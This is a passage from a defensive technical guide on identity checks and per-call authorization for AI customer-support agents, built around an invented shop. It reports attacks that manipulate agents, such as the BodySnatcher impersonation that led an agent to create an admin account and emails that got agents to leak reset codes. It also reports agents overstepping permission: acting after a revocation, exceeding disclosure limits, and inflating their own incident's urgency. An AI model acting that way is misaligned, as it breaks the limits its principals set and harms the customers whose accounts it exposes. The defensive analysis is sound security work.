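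A server that stores conversations still needs to check the conversation identifiers it receives. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes support systems that number their cases in sequence and give each case its own email address. One message copied to a range of those addresses reaches every open case in that range. Random identifiers make the addresses hard to guess, but the server should also check that the sender belongs to the case before adding the message.

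### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT requests and other internal work. Its chatbot can take messages from outside systems such as Slack. *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, from the security company AppOmni, describes a flaw called BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider act as any user of a ServiceNow system by supplying that user's email address. Aaron Costello of AppOmni discovered and named the flaw.

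ServiceNow had shipped every customer the same secret for authenticating outside systems to the chatbot. The software then matched each message to a user by the email address it contained, without requiring further proof. Giving each customer a different secret would have helped, but the secret identifies the connecting system rather than the person writing, so anyone who stole it could still have written as any user.

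AppOmni judged the impersonation a minor risk by itself, partly because the replies went to a preset destination that the attacker couldn't see. The risk became serious because a message could also start AI agents. An example agent from ServiceNow could create records in any table. Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new user with administrator rights. He then set the new user's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page.

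The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello never saw the question, but he waited eight to ten seconds and sent a go-ahead, which the software accepted as the administrator's.

The attacker didn't have to persuade the agent to break a rule, because administrators were allowed to create users. This was an authentication failure, although the public records classify it differently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) appeared in January 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in another catalogue, lists the flaw under CWE-250, the weakness category that also covers excessive agency. That category fits the example agent well but doesn't cover the impersonation.

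ServiceNow fixed the BodySnatcher flaw within a week of AppOmni's report in October 2025 by replacing the shared secrets and removing the agent. AppOmni argues that requiring a second proof of identity when linking a message to an account would have stopped the impersonation before any agent was involved. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow systems, and GCVE's entry lists no known exploitation.

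### Step-up checks for a customer who is signed in

Ruth's unlocked laptop gives whoever picks it up a valid session, so the shop needs a step-up check for sensitive actions. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a standard way to run one, also known as RFC 9470. Suppose someone using Ruth's session asks the shop's agent to send an expensive mixer to a new address:

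1. The agent calls the delivery-address tool, and the host attaches Ruth's token.
2. The order system finds that Ruth last signed in four hours ago. It refuses the call and returns an error that states what it needs, which can be a particular login method, a maximum time since the last login, or both.
3. The host opens the shop's login page outside the chat, and the person signs in again as required.
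4. The authorization server issues a new token that records the method and time of this login.
5. The host repeats the call with the new token, and the order system checks it and makes the change.

The system that holds the data decides whether a login is sufficient, and it often has information that the login system doesn't. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of an online shop that calculates the value of a purchase and requires a stronger login above a certain amount. The model can't waive this requirement, however persuasive the customer is. Renewing a token doesn't change its recorded login time, so the host can't accidentally make an old login look recent.

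Frequent prompts annoy customers. Bertocci and Campbell note that the new token can be valid for a single sensitive call, while the host keeps the older one for routine requests. Their standard lets each company decide which actions need a step-up. The last column of the shop's inventory, which covers control of the account, is a good starting point.

The login method matters too. If Ruth's browser fills in her password automatically, a thief at her open laptop can pass a fresh password check. If her mailbox is also open, he can read a code sent by email. A fingerprint check on her phone would stop him as long as she has the phone with her.

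A locked-out customer has no session to strengthen, so she usually has to rely on a one-time code.

### A one-time code done properly

The code in the Instagram takeovers went to an inbox that the attacker had chosen himself. A well-designed code has these properties:

- The software sends it only to an address that was on file for the account before the chat began.
- It works for one account and one action. A code that Ruth requested to approve a refund can't approve a new recovery address.
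- It works only in the session that requested it.
- It expires after a short time and works once.
- Wrong guesses count against the account, and asking for a new code doesn't clear the count.

As with the address on file, ordinary software should check the code and keep it away from the model, so the customer should type it into a form field, not the chat.

The message should also state what the code will do, such as "This code changes the email address on your account." A thief may phone Ruth, pretend to be the shop and ask her to read the code out, and a clear message gives her a chance to notice that the request is suspicious. NIST doesn't count any code that people type by hand as resistant to phishing, because someone who tricks the owner into revealing it can pass it on.

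NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* call for login codes to have at least six random digits and expire within ten minutes. They bar sending login codes by email, but the ban doesn't cover recovery codes or codes that confirm a new email address. By this standard, the shop may email a code to a locked-out customer but can't count an emailed code as a second login factor. A small shop might still decide that an emailed code is better than no step-up check.

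### How long guessing takes

A thief who can't read the code may try to guess it. Each guess at a six-digit code has a one in a million chance. If the software issues a fresh code for every guess, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about 693,000 guesses, by the same formula used for repeated tries at persuading a model. If the code stayed the same and the thief never repeated a guess, his chance would reach 50% after 500,000. Fresh codes therefore slow him down only a little, and protection depends mainly on limiting the number of guesses.

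NIST caps consecutive failures at 100 per account, after which the service must disable that login method. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 0.01% chance of success. But a thief who doesn't care whose account he gets can make 100 guesses on each of many accounts, and with about 6,900 accounts he would have an even chance of getting into at least one. The company also needs a limit on failures across all accounts, or at least an alarm.

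Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got past a support chat's attempt limit, which counted guesses by the text of the email address. Several spellings of an address can lead to the same inbox, and respelling it gave them three more guesses at the same code. The software should look up the account first and count failures against the account's internal number. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also write that the trick is futile if each attempt triggers a new code. That isn't quite right, because at one guess a second an attacker would still have a 50% chance of success within eight days, although the owner would receive hundreds of thousands of emails.

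Automated phone lines made guessing even easier because callers could hang up, redial and get a new set of tries. In one case Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the phone system asked for the last four digits of the customer's Social Security number, and they took over an account by guessing them. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and unlike a one-time code, the digits don't change between calls. At three tries a call, 3,334 calls cover every possibility, and half that number gives an even chance of success. If each call takes two minutes, trying them all takes about 111 hours on one phone line or about 11 hours on ten.

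A cap of 100 failures across all calls would cut the thief's chance to 1%, which is still high because he can try to guess the secrets of many customers. The phone system should instead send a random code to the address on file, and calls and chats should share one count of failures.

A strict cap also lets anyone lock Ruth out by guessing wrong on purpose. NIST says it chose a cap of 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. It suggests softer measures before the cap takes effect, such as a test to detect automated programs and a delay after each failure that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour.

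### How each channel misidentifies people

Many support agents also answer email and phone calls, which usually have no session. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's article summarises De Ceukelaire's talk at DEF CON 34. His research on AI agents earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies over a few weekends. In most of the findings on identity, software accepts something the sender controls as proof of who the sender is.

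#### Email

The sender of an email can put any name and address in the From line. Some agents looked up the account that matched the From line and acted on it. They sent the reply to the real customer, but also to anyone the attacker had copied on the original email. An agent should treat an unverified email as a message from a stranger and send replies about an account only to the address on file.

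Mail servers can check whether a message comes from a server authorized to send for a given domain. This check did not help when an email named two senders. The mail system checked the attacker's address, but the agent looked up the customer's, and the reply went to the attacker. Software should reject any message with more than one sender and pass the checked address directly to the account lookup, so that no later program uses a different one.

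Even a genuine email from the customer's mailbox may not reflect what she wants. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack that makes the customer's out-of-office reply carry the attacker's instruction back to the support agent. The message passes every check because her mail server did send it. An agent should ignore automatic replies and ask the customer to sign in and approve any change to an account. NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a check that requires a deliberate response from the person, which an automatic reply can't provide.

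Another fault lets an attacker sign in as himself and read another customer's record. Email addresses can contain comments, which mail servers discard. In the case described, the mail system ignored the comment and delivered to the attacker's inbox, but the company's database request treated the comment as a second address and returned the profile of the customer who used that address. Developers can avoid this by looking up customers by the account number in the session. If they must use an email address, they should convert it to one standard form when it arrives and encode it properly in every later request.

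The company's own accounts are also at risk, because support inboxes often receive password-reset codes for services the company uses, such as social media. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how they got an agent that reads such an inbox to pass a code to an outsider. The company should register those accounts with a separate email address whose inbox the agent can't read.

#### Phone

Many phone systems accept a caller whose number matches the one on the account. Callers can fake the displayed number, so the match can help find the account but can't prove who is calling. To verify the caller, the system can hang up and call the number on file. That fails if a thief has moved the customer's number to his own phone. NIST advises checking for a recent SIM change or number transfer before relying on the phone network.

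NIST forbids voice comparison as a form of biometric authentication. This matters for companies replacing phone menus with AI agents that speak, because the agent already hears the caller and comparing voices might seem a convenient check.

### When Ruth has lost both her email and her phone

Ruth tells the shop that she has lost her phone and can no longer use her old inbox. If she still knows her password, she can sign in, and NIST doesn't count this as account recovery. She can then ask to replace her recovery address, with the notices and waiting period described below. If she has also forgotten her password, she needs one of NIST's four recovery methods.

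| Method | What NIST requires | What Ruth must have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | At least 64 random bits. The service stores only a scrambled form and replaces the code after use. | Kept the code she received when she opened the account |
| Issued recovery code | At least six digits, sent to an address on file. It expires after 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post in the contiguous US and 30 days by post elsewhere. | Confirmed a second email address or her postal address |
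| Recovery contact | A code sent to a trusted person, with up to 24 hours of extra time to pass it on | Named a friend or relative |
| Repeated identity proofing | The service repeats its original identity check and compares the result with the account. | Proved her identity to the shop when she joined |

One code from any of the first three rows is enough for an account like Ruth's, which has only a password. For accounts with two-factor login, NIST asks for two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a login method the customer still has, such as her password. Otherwise a thief who could read the customer's email could use recovery to get around the second factor. If the account has been through identity proofing, repeating the proofing is also enough.

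Repeating identity proofing won't help Ruth because the shop never checked who she was. A passport scan could show that the sender is called Ruth, but the shop has only a name to compare it with. A selfie has the same limit, and NIST warns that faces aren't secrets because anyone can take or find a photograph. But the shop has a signed form on file for the café's trade account, so a support worker can compare new paperwork with that.

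Although the shop has been posting parcels to Ruth for years, a letter could still go to a thief, because a signed-in customer can change the delivery address in the chat and a thief who briefly used her session could have replaced it. NIST requires the service to confirm a recovery address by sending a code there and having the customer enter it. The shop could include a printed code in a customer's first parcel and invite her to enter it on the settings page. Because many people won't bother, the shop should remind them, and it should also offer new customers a recovery code to save when they open an account and explain what it is for.

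If Ruth has none of these, the shop probably can't restore her account under NIST's rules. NIST lets a service add its own recovery method, such as talking to a support worker, if the service documents a risk analysis. But for accounts that never went through identity proofing, NIST requires one of the three kinds of code. The cautious reading is that a support worker can't waive the code, even if Ruth sounds convincing.

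The shop can still do things that are safe whoever is asking. It can cancel an unshipped order and refund the card that paid for it, because the money reaches the real Ruth either way. She can then open a new account, losing some order history, which is annoying but bearable at a kitchen shop. *Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021) strongly recommends reading about identity in customer service alongside account recovery because the two overlap. Support workers need to know in advance which requests they can grant without proof of identity.

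### Notices and a waiting period

Every recovery must trigger a notice to the customer. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send the notice to all of them. Services can skip postal addresses unless the account has no other kind of address, or the only other one is the address that received the recovery code. The notice must explain what to do if the customer didn't make the request. In the Instagram takeovers as described, the attackers didn't need access to the owners' inboxes, so an emailed notice would have reached the real owners.

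A waiting period gives the account owner time to object before a thief can change the password. If she is notified only afterward, she has already lost the account. NIST mentions that recovery may involve "extended waiting times" but doesn't specify how long they should be. For Ruth's request, the shop might send notices to her old email address and phone number, leave the account unchanged for seven days, and then make the change if nobody has objected.

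The notices are useful because, if a thief is behind the change, the real Ruth probably still has her inbox and can cancel the request. If she made the request herself and can't read the notices, the change goes ahead anyway. Seven days without a cancellation are only weak evidence that the request is hers, because she may be on holiday or no longer check that address. The shop therefore shouldn't treat them as proof of identity. It should use the waiting period in addition to a recovery code, or as protection when a customer signs in with her password and replaces the address.

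If a thief has already put his own address on Ruth's account, he will receive the recovery notice and can cancel her attempt to regain access. The shop should keep old addresses for some months, send notices to those as well, and have a support worker settle disputes instead of siding with whoever controls the newest address. It should also block purchases with saved cards during the wait, so that whoever is in the account can't spend Ruth's money.

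### Weighing lockouts against takeovers

Rules like these will lock out some real owners. In a simple model of a support worker handling requests that come with no proof, let *q* be the share that come from thieves, *T* the harm from a takeover and *L* the harm from locking out a real owner. Granting the requests does less harm on average than refusing them only if *q* × *T* is less than (1 − *q*) × *L*, so *q* must be below *L* / (*L* + *T*). If a takeover does 20 times as much harm as a lockout, the limit is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

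A takeover normally harms the victim at least as much as a lockout, because she loses the account and someone else gains control of it. *T* is then at least as large as *L*, so the limit cannot exceed one half. A lockout from an Instagram business account may cost the owner her income. That is a reason to spend more on recovery methods, but a weak reason to accept less proof, because a takeover would cost her that income too.

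A waiting period makes honest customers wait a week, but it raises the limit by giving real owners time to notice and cancel fraudulent requests. If they cancel 80% of them, the average cost of a thief's request falls from 20 times the cost of a lockout to four times, and the limit rises from 5% to 20%. The 80% is an invented figure, and the real one depends on how many customers keep their contact details up to date.

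NIST similarly holds that failing to cancel a compromised login method usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. That favours cancelling a method when someone reports it lost or stolen, even if the report might be false, because a wrongly disabled password is easier to put right than a stolen account.

The share of thieves also depends on the policy. If the shop becomes known for restoring accounts based on a good story, more thieves will try it and *q* will rise. The shop may no longer meet a limit it met last year, so it should count how many restored accounts their owners later dispute.

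## Checking each action before it runs

The shop knows from Ruth's session who is in the chat, but it still has to decide whether to run each call the agent makes for her. It can't decide this from the list of tools, because the engineers wrote that list before anyone knew which order Ruth would ask about or how much money she would want back. With per-call authorization, the shop can decide because it checks each call with values such as the order and refund amount filled in.

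### Having a tool and being allowed to use it this way

Mellafe Zuvic calls choosing an agent's tools "capability gating" and argues that common agent frameworks treat it as authorization. An agent with the refund tool on its list can issue refunds, but that doesn't establish whether it may refund £400 on a particular order to the person now in the chat.

Many frameworks also compare the values in a call with a schema, which describes the form each input must take. A schema can require an amount to be a number and an account identifier to be text, but a thief's account identifier also passes this check because it is text.

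Short-lived tokens that carry a customer's rights catch an action on the wrong account, but they don't check the amount, the new address or how long ago the customer logged in.

### When the agent may and the customer may not

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn Hardy's confused deputy into a condition that software can test. They write *R* for the set of permissions in a system. Each permission is a pair, so (Ruth, Ruth's account) in *R* means that Ruth may access her account. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a signed-in user and both of these hold:

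- (user, target) is not in *R*;
- (agent, target) is in *R*.

In their example, an employee without access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access and answers. Owen's case at the shop works the same way, because the agent may open Ruth's account but Owen may not.

Like Hardy's capability, the condition doesn't detect the stranger who passes as Ruth, because its first line is false once the software has recorded him as her. It also assumes that the user is signed in, and the Instagram attackers were not. A company can extend it by treating an anonymous visitor as a user with very few permissions. A recovery tool that sends a link to any address supplied in the chat then meets the condition, because an anonymous visitor has no right to redirect someone's reset link.

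Checking only the person and the account is also too coarse for a support desk. Ruth may open her café's trade account, but she may not change its email address by chat. The shop therefore needs to check the person, action and account together, as in the function *allow(person, action, account)*.

### Three permissions for one call

If a shop's software checks only whether the AI agent may make a call, a customer named Owen can use the agent to get into Ruth's account. The software must also check whether Owen has permission.

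These two checks still let through some calls that nobody wanted. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipe ideas, looks up the user's medical records to find dietary restrictions. The assistant has access to the records, and they belong to the user, but suggesting recipes doesn't require them. The task must also permit the call.

Dropping the agent's own permission would cause a different problem. The agent could then do anything the customer can do, including closing her account, and one misunderstanding could cost her everything in it. So a call *c* needs all three:

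*allowed(c) = agent(c) and customer(c) and task(c)*

| Call at the invented shop | Agent may? | Customer may? | Task calls for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks where her parcel is, and the agent reads her order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run |
| Owen asks the agent to read Ruth's order | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Ruth asks whether she could cancel an order, and the agent cancels it | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
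| Ruth asks the agent to close her account, which the shop allows only on the settings page | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The third permission is the hardest to check. The shop's database records which account belongs to Ruth, but what she wants today is in her messages, and something has to interpret them. Siu and colleagues consider this problem unsolved because a language model can judge whether an action serves a task but may do so inconsistently, especially when someone is trying to mislead it. Kanchi argues that real organisations can't set permissions task by task, because assignments change hourly while access rules change slowly.

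That objection is strong for engineers who share a software pipeline but weaker for a support desk, where requests are predictable enough that developers can list the calls each one needs. The formula also limits the harm a poor judge can do, because it requires all three permissions. A model that misreads the task may refuse Ruth needlessly or allow a call she didn't want, but it can't give Owen access that the customer check denies him.

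For a sensitive action, once the shop has established that the person is Ruth, it can show her the exact change on a page outside the chat and ask her to confirm it, so it doesn't have to interpret what she wants.

### What common frameworks do by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three popular products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined a fixed version of each to see whether the software checks the specific values in a model's request against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the request if it can't tell whether the policy allows it.

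LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the form of the inputs and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe a call, but a function's return value doesn't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes the model's values to it. If the name is wrong, the model gets a "tool not found" message, and nothing records a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets a company choose the permitted actions and restrict the API key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and payment the model specified.

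All three therefore limit an agent's tools by default, but none authorizes the values the agent passes to them. The audit covers only what the code does as delivered. A company can add its own check to any of them, and Stripe's remote service may do more than its public code. Mellafe Zuvic claims no specific vulnerability in any product.

A general library can't be expected to know who owns which account at a kitchen shop, but it could refuse to run any tool that makes changes until the developer supplies a policy for it. Currently, a developer who forgets the check may not notice, because the agent still works in a demonstration.

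Managed platforms have a related gap. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. Every call passes through Amazon's access rules, which is more than the libraries provide. But the rules check the role assigned to the agent, not the person it is working for. In the formula's terms, the platform checks *agent(c)* and leaves *customer(c)* to the company.

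### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and involves no language model. It puts each call through five stages:

1. *Scope.* The policy must list the tool. An unlisted or misspelled name leads to a refusal.
2. *Authorization.* Where the policy restricts an input, such as the destination of a payout, the value must be on a list of permitted ones.
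3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a limit.
4. *Idempotency.* A tool that changes something may need an idempotency key, a label that lets a system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key must come from the surrounding software.
5. *Default deny.* Only a call that has passed every stage runs. Any error counts as a refusal.

In the main demonstration, a payment agent receives a scripted model output with a call to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's ordinary path executes the call. With ScopeGate in front, the call fails at the second stage because the attacker's account isn't on the merchant's list.

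ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attacks, which included lookalike characters, invisible spaces, values of the wrong type and altered tool names. In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for every refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two harmless ones.

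An early version had an easily reproduced flaw in how it handled "not a number", a special value computers use for the result of an impossible calculation. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. The prototype refused a payment only if the amount was above the ceiling, so it let "not a number" through. The corrected version approves a payment only if the amount is within the allowed range, so it refuses "not a number". Other checks should work the same way, allowing an action only when a stated condition is true and refusing it otherwise.

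One author wrote ScopeGate and the fixed attacks, and ran these tests against a simulated payment system. No outside team has reported trying to break the control. The evidence that it rarely refuses honest customers is even weaker. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a control that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The design is more persuasive than the counts, because rewording a message doesn't change the result of a comparison with a list.

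ScopeGate's published procedure tests each value against its own list but does not check how the values relate to the person in the chat, which a support desk needs. If the shop put all its customers' accounts on one list, Ruth's account number would pass even when Owen supplied it. To prevent this, the shop would have to build a separate list for each session or check ownership directly.

### The shop's "change recovery address" call, worked through

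The shop took "change recovery address" away from its agent because the settings page already offers it. Suppose customers keep asking for it in the chat, and the shop decides to restore it for those who have signed in. The function that receives the call could work like this:

```
change_recovery_address(call, session):
  try:
    require session is valid and signed in
    customer = session.customer
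    account  = session.account        # the call has no account field
    new      = standard_form(call.new_address)

    start transaction
      require owner(account) == customer
      require type(account) == "personal"
      require account is not frozen

      proof = session.step_up
      require proof.time is within the last 5 minutes
      require proof.approved == (change address, account, new)
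      require proof is unused

      mark proof as used
      save pending change (account, new, due in 7 days)
      queue notices to every address on file
    commit
    return "pending"

  on any error or failed requirement:
    undo everything
    return "refused"
```

"Require" means the function refuses unless the condition is true. It therefore refuses when a date is missing or a record is unreadable, which avoids ScopeGate's early mistake.

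The model supplies only the new address. The account comes from the session, so the model has no field for Ruth's number if Owen gives it. The ownership check is still needed because an account's owner can change while a session is open. If the café changed hands this morning, its former owner may still have a browser signed in to its account.

The step-up proof is a server record that the customer has just proved her identity again. It names one action, one account and one new address. The shop's page displays all three before she approves them, so she can notice if the model has miscopied the address. Her approval also shows that she wants this particular change, which settles the question about the task.

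If a thief at Ruth's open laptop gets past the step-up authentication, the function still only schedules the change, and the waiting period gives her time to cancel it.

"Start transaction" and "commit" mark the start and end of a group of database steps that succeed or fail together. Without them, a crash partway through could leave the change saved but the notices lost, and Ruth would not be warned that her recovery address was about to change.

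The same function should serve the settings page and the support workers' software, with suitable rules for each. Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where to put a check. A check close to the model can use the customer's request, but another program may reach the tool by a route that avoids the check. A check close to the data can't be bypassed, but it has less information about the conversation. Ownership and step-up rules belong with the account data because they don't depend on the chat. The host program can test whether a call fits the task, and a mistake there doesn't open anyone else's account.

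### Why a list of permitted addresses fails

ScopeGate's second stage suits payouts because a merchant has one or two verified bank accounts, and almost every legitimate payout goes to one of them. A list of the addresses on file would also have suited the Instagram recovery tool.

Changing a recovery address is different because the call adds an address that isn't on file yet. If the shop permits only addresses on the list, Ruth can never change hers, but if it permits any valid address, the stranger's passes too. Nothing about the address itself shows whose it is, because a thief's mailbox and a customer's new mailbox may both be a day old and with the same provider.

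Some checks on the address are still worthwhile, such as sending a code there or refusing an address that already belongs to another customer. These prevent accidents but don't show that Ruth requested the change. Evidence of that has to come from facts about the request, such as who is signed in, how recently they proved their identity, what they approved and whether anybody objected during the wait.

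Payouts have the same problem one step earlier. When a merchant changes banks, somebody has to decide whether to add the new account to the verified list, so payouts are only as secure as the procedure for changing that list. For a bank account, that procedure can involve paperwork. The recovery address often has no stronger check behind it, so the shop needs the step-up authentication and the waiting period.

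### Where the policy gets its facts

A check outside the model loses its value if it relies on the model for the facts it is supposed to verify. For example, if a function accepted an input called "customer verified" and the model filled in "yes", a stranger who had persuaded the model would pass the check, even though the software was deterministic.

Under Mellafe Zuvic's strict version of the rule, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. This excludes rules that a model drafted before launch, values that software copied from the chat into the session, and settings that software fetches from somewhere the model can write to. By this standard, Progent's model-written policies are circular, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it.

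The strict version may have more drawbacks than benefits. A rule drafted by a model is no worse for its origin if an engineer reviews it carefully. The danger comes from rules that take effect without review and from facts about the customer that have passed through the conversation.

Mellafe Zuvic also wants the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation so that nobody can alter it midway. This is right for rules such as "a change of address needs a recent step-up", but the shop should read facts from its own records at every call. If Ruth reports a theft while a thief is chatting on her laptop, the software has to detect that her account is now frozen.

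### Permission that lapses before the change

An agent can correctly pass a permission check, then make a change after someone has withdrawn that permission. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem.

One experiment used three tasks from τ-bench: an address change, a return and a cancellation. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account holder could revoke, revoked it immediately before the agent's first change, and ran each task once with each of five models. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made the change in all three tasks. The fifth, a small Qwen model that rarely finished any task, made it in one. The benchmark's official scorer gave full marks to all 13 changes because it checks only the final database, not whether the change was still permitted.

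When the agents saw a notice of the revocation, they held back. In a larger study with 18 tasks, the strongest models also generally respected a revocation they knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs when nobody told it about the revocation, and in one of 36 when it received a notice. In many of the runs without a notice, the models had no way to learn of the revocation, so better training wouldn't have helped.

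The remedy is to check the permission in the same indivisible step that writes the change. The shop's function does this by reading the freeze flag and saving the request in one transaction. The shop then waits seven days before applying the change, which leaves a much longer gap in which Ruth may report a theft or close the account. The wait protects customers only if the program that applies the change runs a second transaction to confirm that the owner is the same, nobody has frozen the account or cancelled the request, and the customer has entered the code sent to the new address.

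Santos-Grueiro also describes a subtler mistake, in which software combines valid pieces of different approvals. Suppose Ruth passes a step-up to approve a new address, and two minutes later a thief picks up her laptop and asks for a different one. Software that checks separately for a recent step-up and a requested address finds both and accepts the thief's address. The shop's function rejects the thief's request because the proof names the address Ruth approved.

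Keeping the check and the change in one step is harder when the data is split between two systems. If a separate fraud service stores the freeze flag, the shop's database can't lock it while writing. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the fraud service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact change and the shop's system uses it up as it writes. A freeze that arrives after the permit is issued has no effect until the permit expires. The shop can avoid the problem by keeping the freeze flag in the same database as the recovery address.

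Operations that took about 50 milliseconds ran less than a millisecond slower on average with Santos-Grueiro's software than with a simpler direct check, so speed is not an obstacle to using it. Its guarantees depend on every change passing through the protected step, and a forgotten administrative script that bypasses that step would break them.

### Calls that are harmless alone and harmful together

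A check that looks at each tool call separately can approve every step of a sequence that should be stopped. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' tools, gives the example of one tool that reads database records and another that updates projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each call is acceptable alone, but reading records and then updating a project can send private data to an outside service, so the system refuses the update after the read.

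The same problem arises with refunds. If the shop caps each refund at £50, eight refunds of £45 all pass, and the shop pays out £360. ScopeGate's ceiling wouldn't catch this either, because it checks each amount separately. The shop needs a running total for each account and probably another for all the agent's refunds.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured how much a running total helps. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the user had consented to only a limited total. The agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total reduced the failures to zero and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never went over the limit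 even without a guard, so the failure rate depends on the model.

Software can't catch some harmful combinations by watching one conversation, even if it keeps the full history. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose the assistant offers ten o'clock when her other appointment is an ordinary meeting and eleven o'clock when it is a confidential interview. Both offers are honest and permitted, but someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview from an offer of eleven.

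A monitor that checks each conversation separately and never raises a false alarm will miss this leak. Offering ten o'clock breaks no rule, and neither does offering eleven, so the monitor must allow both. The leak exists only in the difference between the two conversations.

The paper's experiment with nine language models as judges is consistent with the proof. Eight never blocked a step of such a conversation in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked these steps about as rarely as harmless ones. When the judges saw the two conversations side by side, eight of the nine flagged the problem every time. A company can therefore compare conversations afterwards, accept some false alarms, or keep the private fact away from the model that writes the reply.

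The easiest choice for a support desk is usually to keep the fact from the agent, and the shop's "start recovery" tool already hides whether an account exists. A fraud score should also be hidden, because an agent that saw it might promise slower service to suspected customers, and thieves could use the difference to learn which accounts the shop is watching. How often agents leak information this way is unclear. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

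An agent can also cause harm with a single permitted call. In Kanchi's experiments with competing agents, a software monitor and a model acting as judge each blocked every attempt to interfere directly with another agent's work. Neither stopped an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own incident and pushing the other out of the queue, because changing its own incident was within its assignment. At the shop, an agent allowed to open tickets could write that a customer has passed an identity check when she hasn't. The ticket system should take the verification status from the session record and ignore any claim about it in the ticket text.

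### Which requirements remain unmet

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorizing agents. They rated ten families of mechanisms, such as access tokens and sandboxes, against each requirement. The right-hand column below applies the requirements to the invented shop.

| Requirement | What the review found | At the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every call to a verified person | Largely solved within one organisation, weak between organisations | The token names both the customer and the agent |
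| State explicitly what the agent may do for that person | Good components, but no shared way to express a task | A fixed list of calls for each kind of request |
| Narrow the authority at each hand-over | Possible, but the receiver often can't verify it | Matters if one agent passes work to another |
| Limit what calls add up to | No mechanism rated better than partial | Running totals for refunds, and a wait after address changes |
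| Let permission expire or be withdrawn | Expiry works, but few systems notice that a task has ended | Check again when the change takes effect |
| Enforce rules outside the model | Working research systems, but no standard method | The checked function |
| Keep a record that nobody can quietly alter | Largely solved within one organisation | Log each decision with its reason |

The fourth requirement is the least satisfied. The review found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information based on its assigned task. This is harder than capping refunds because facts can't be added up like amounts of money. An agent allowed to read a customer's postcode, order history and delivery times could reveal when she is away from home, even though no single tool returns that information.

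Surapani and colleagues suggest that a single company running one agent with a fixed set of tools can start with three requirements: identity, enforcement outside the model, and records. They consider the others less urgent because authority passes between so few parties. That is reasonable advice for an ordinary internal assistant, but a support agent serves people the company has no reason to trust, and two routine-looking calls can be enough to take over an account. Before a company lets a support agent change recovery addresses, it should also limit sequences of calls and add a second check at the time of the change. Both are manageable at that scale because the engineers can name the few sequences that end in a takeover, even though no general method exists for finding all of them.

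## Approving, testing and monitoring

The checked function at the invented shop uses the shop's own records to make decisions, but some requests depend on evidence that those records don't hold. When a café gets a new owner, somebody has to compare a signed form with the one on file, and when two people claim the same account, somebody has to weigh the evidence each has sent. A support worker should approve or refuse these changes before the system makes them.

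### Which requests go to a person

A person should decide a request when a mistake would be hard to undo and the evidence takes judgment to assess. At the shop, this applies to a new email address on a trade account, a disputed account, and a refund above the agent's limit. Software can handle sending a reset link to the address on file, and involving a worker would only add delay. A worker's approval can't replace a missing recovery code.

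Having people review every request is expensive. If the shop grew into a marketplace with 50,000 recovery requests a day, and each review took two minutes, reviewers would spend about 1,667 hours a day on them.

| Share sent to people | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 1,667 | 208 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 167 | 21 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 33 | 4 |

These shift counts assume eight hours of review without breaks. If a worker reviews for six of those hours, the first row needs 278 people and the last nearly six. Two minutes per case is also optimistic for the last row, because the requests that reach a person are the hardest ones. At ten minutes each, those 1,000 cases fill about 21 eight-hour shifts.

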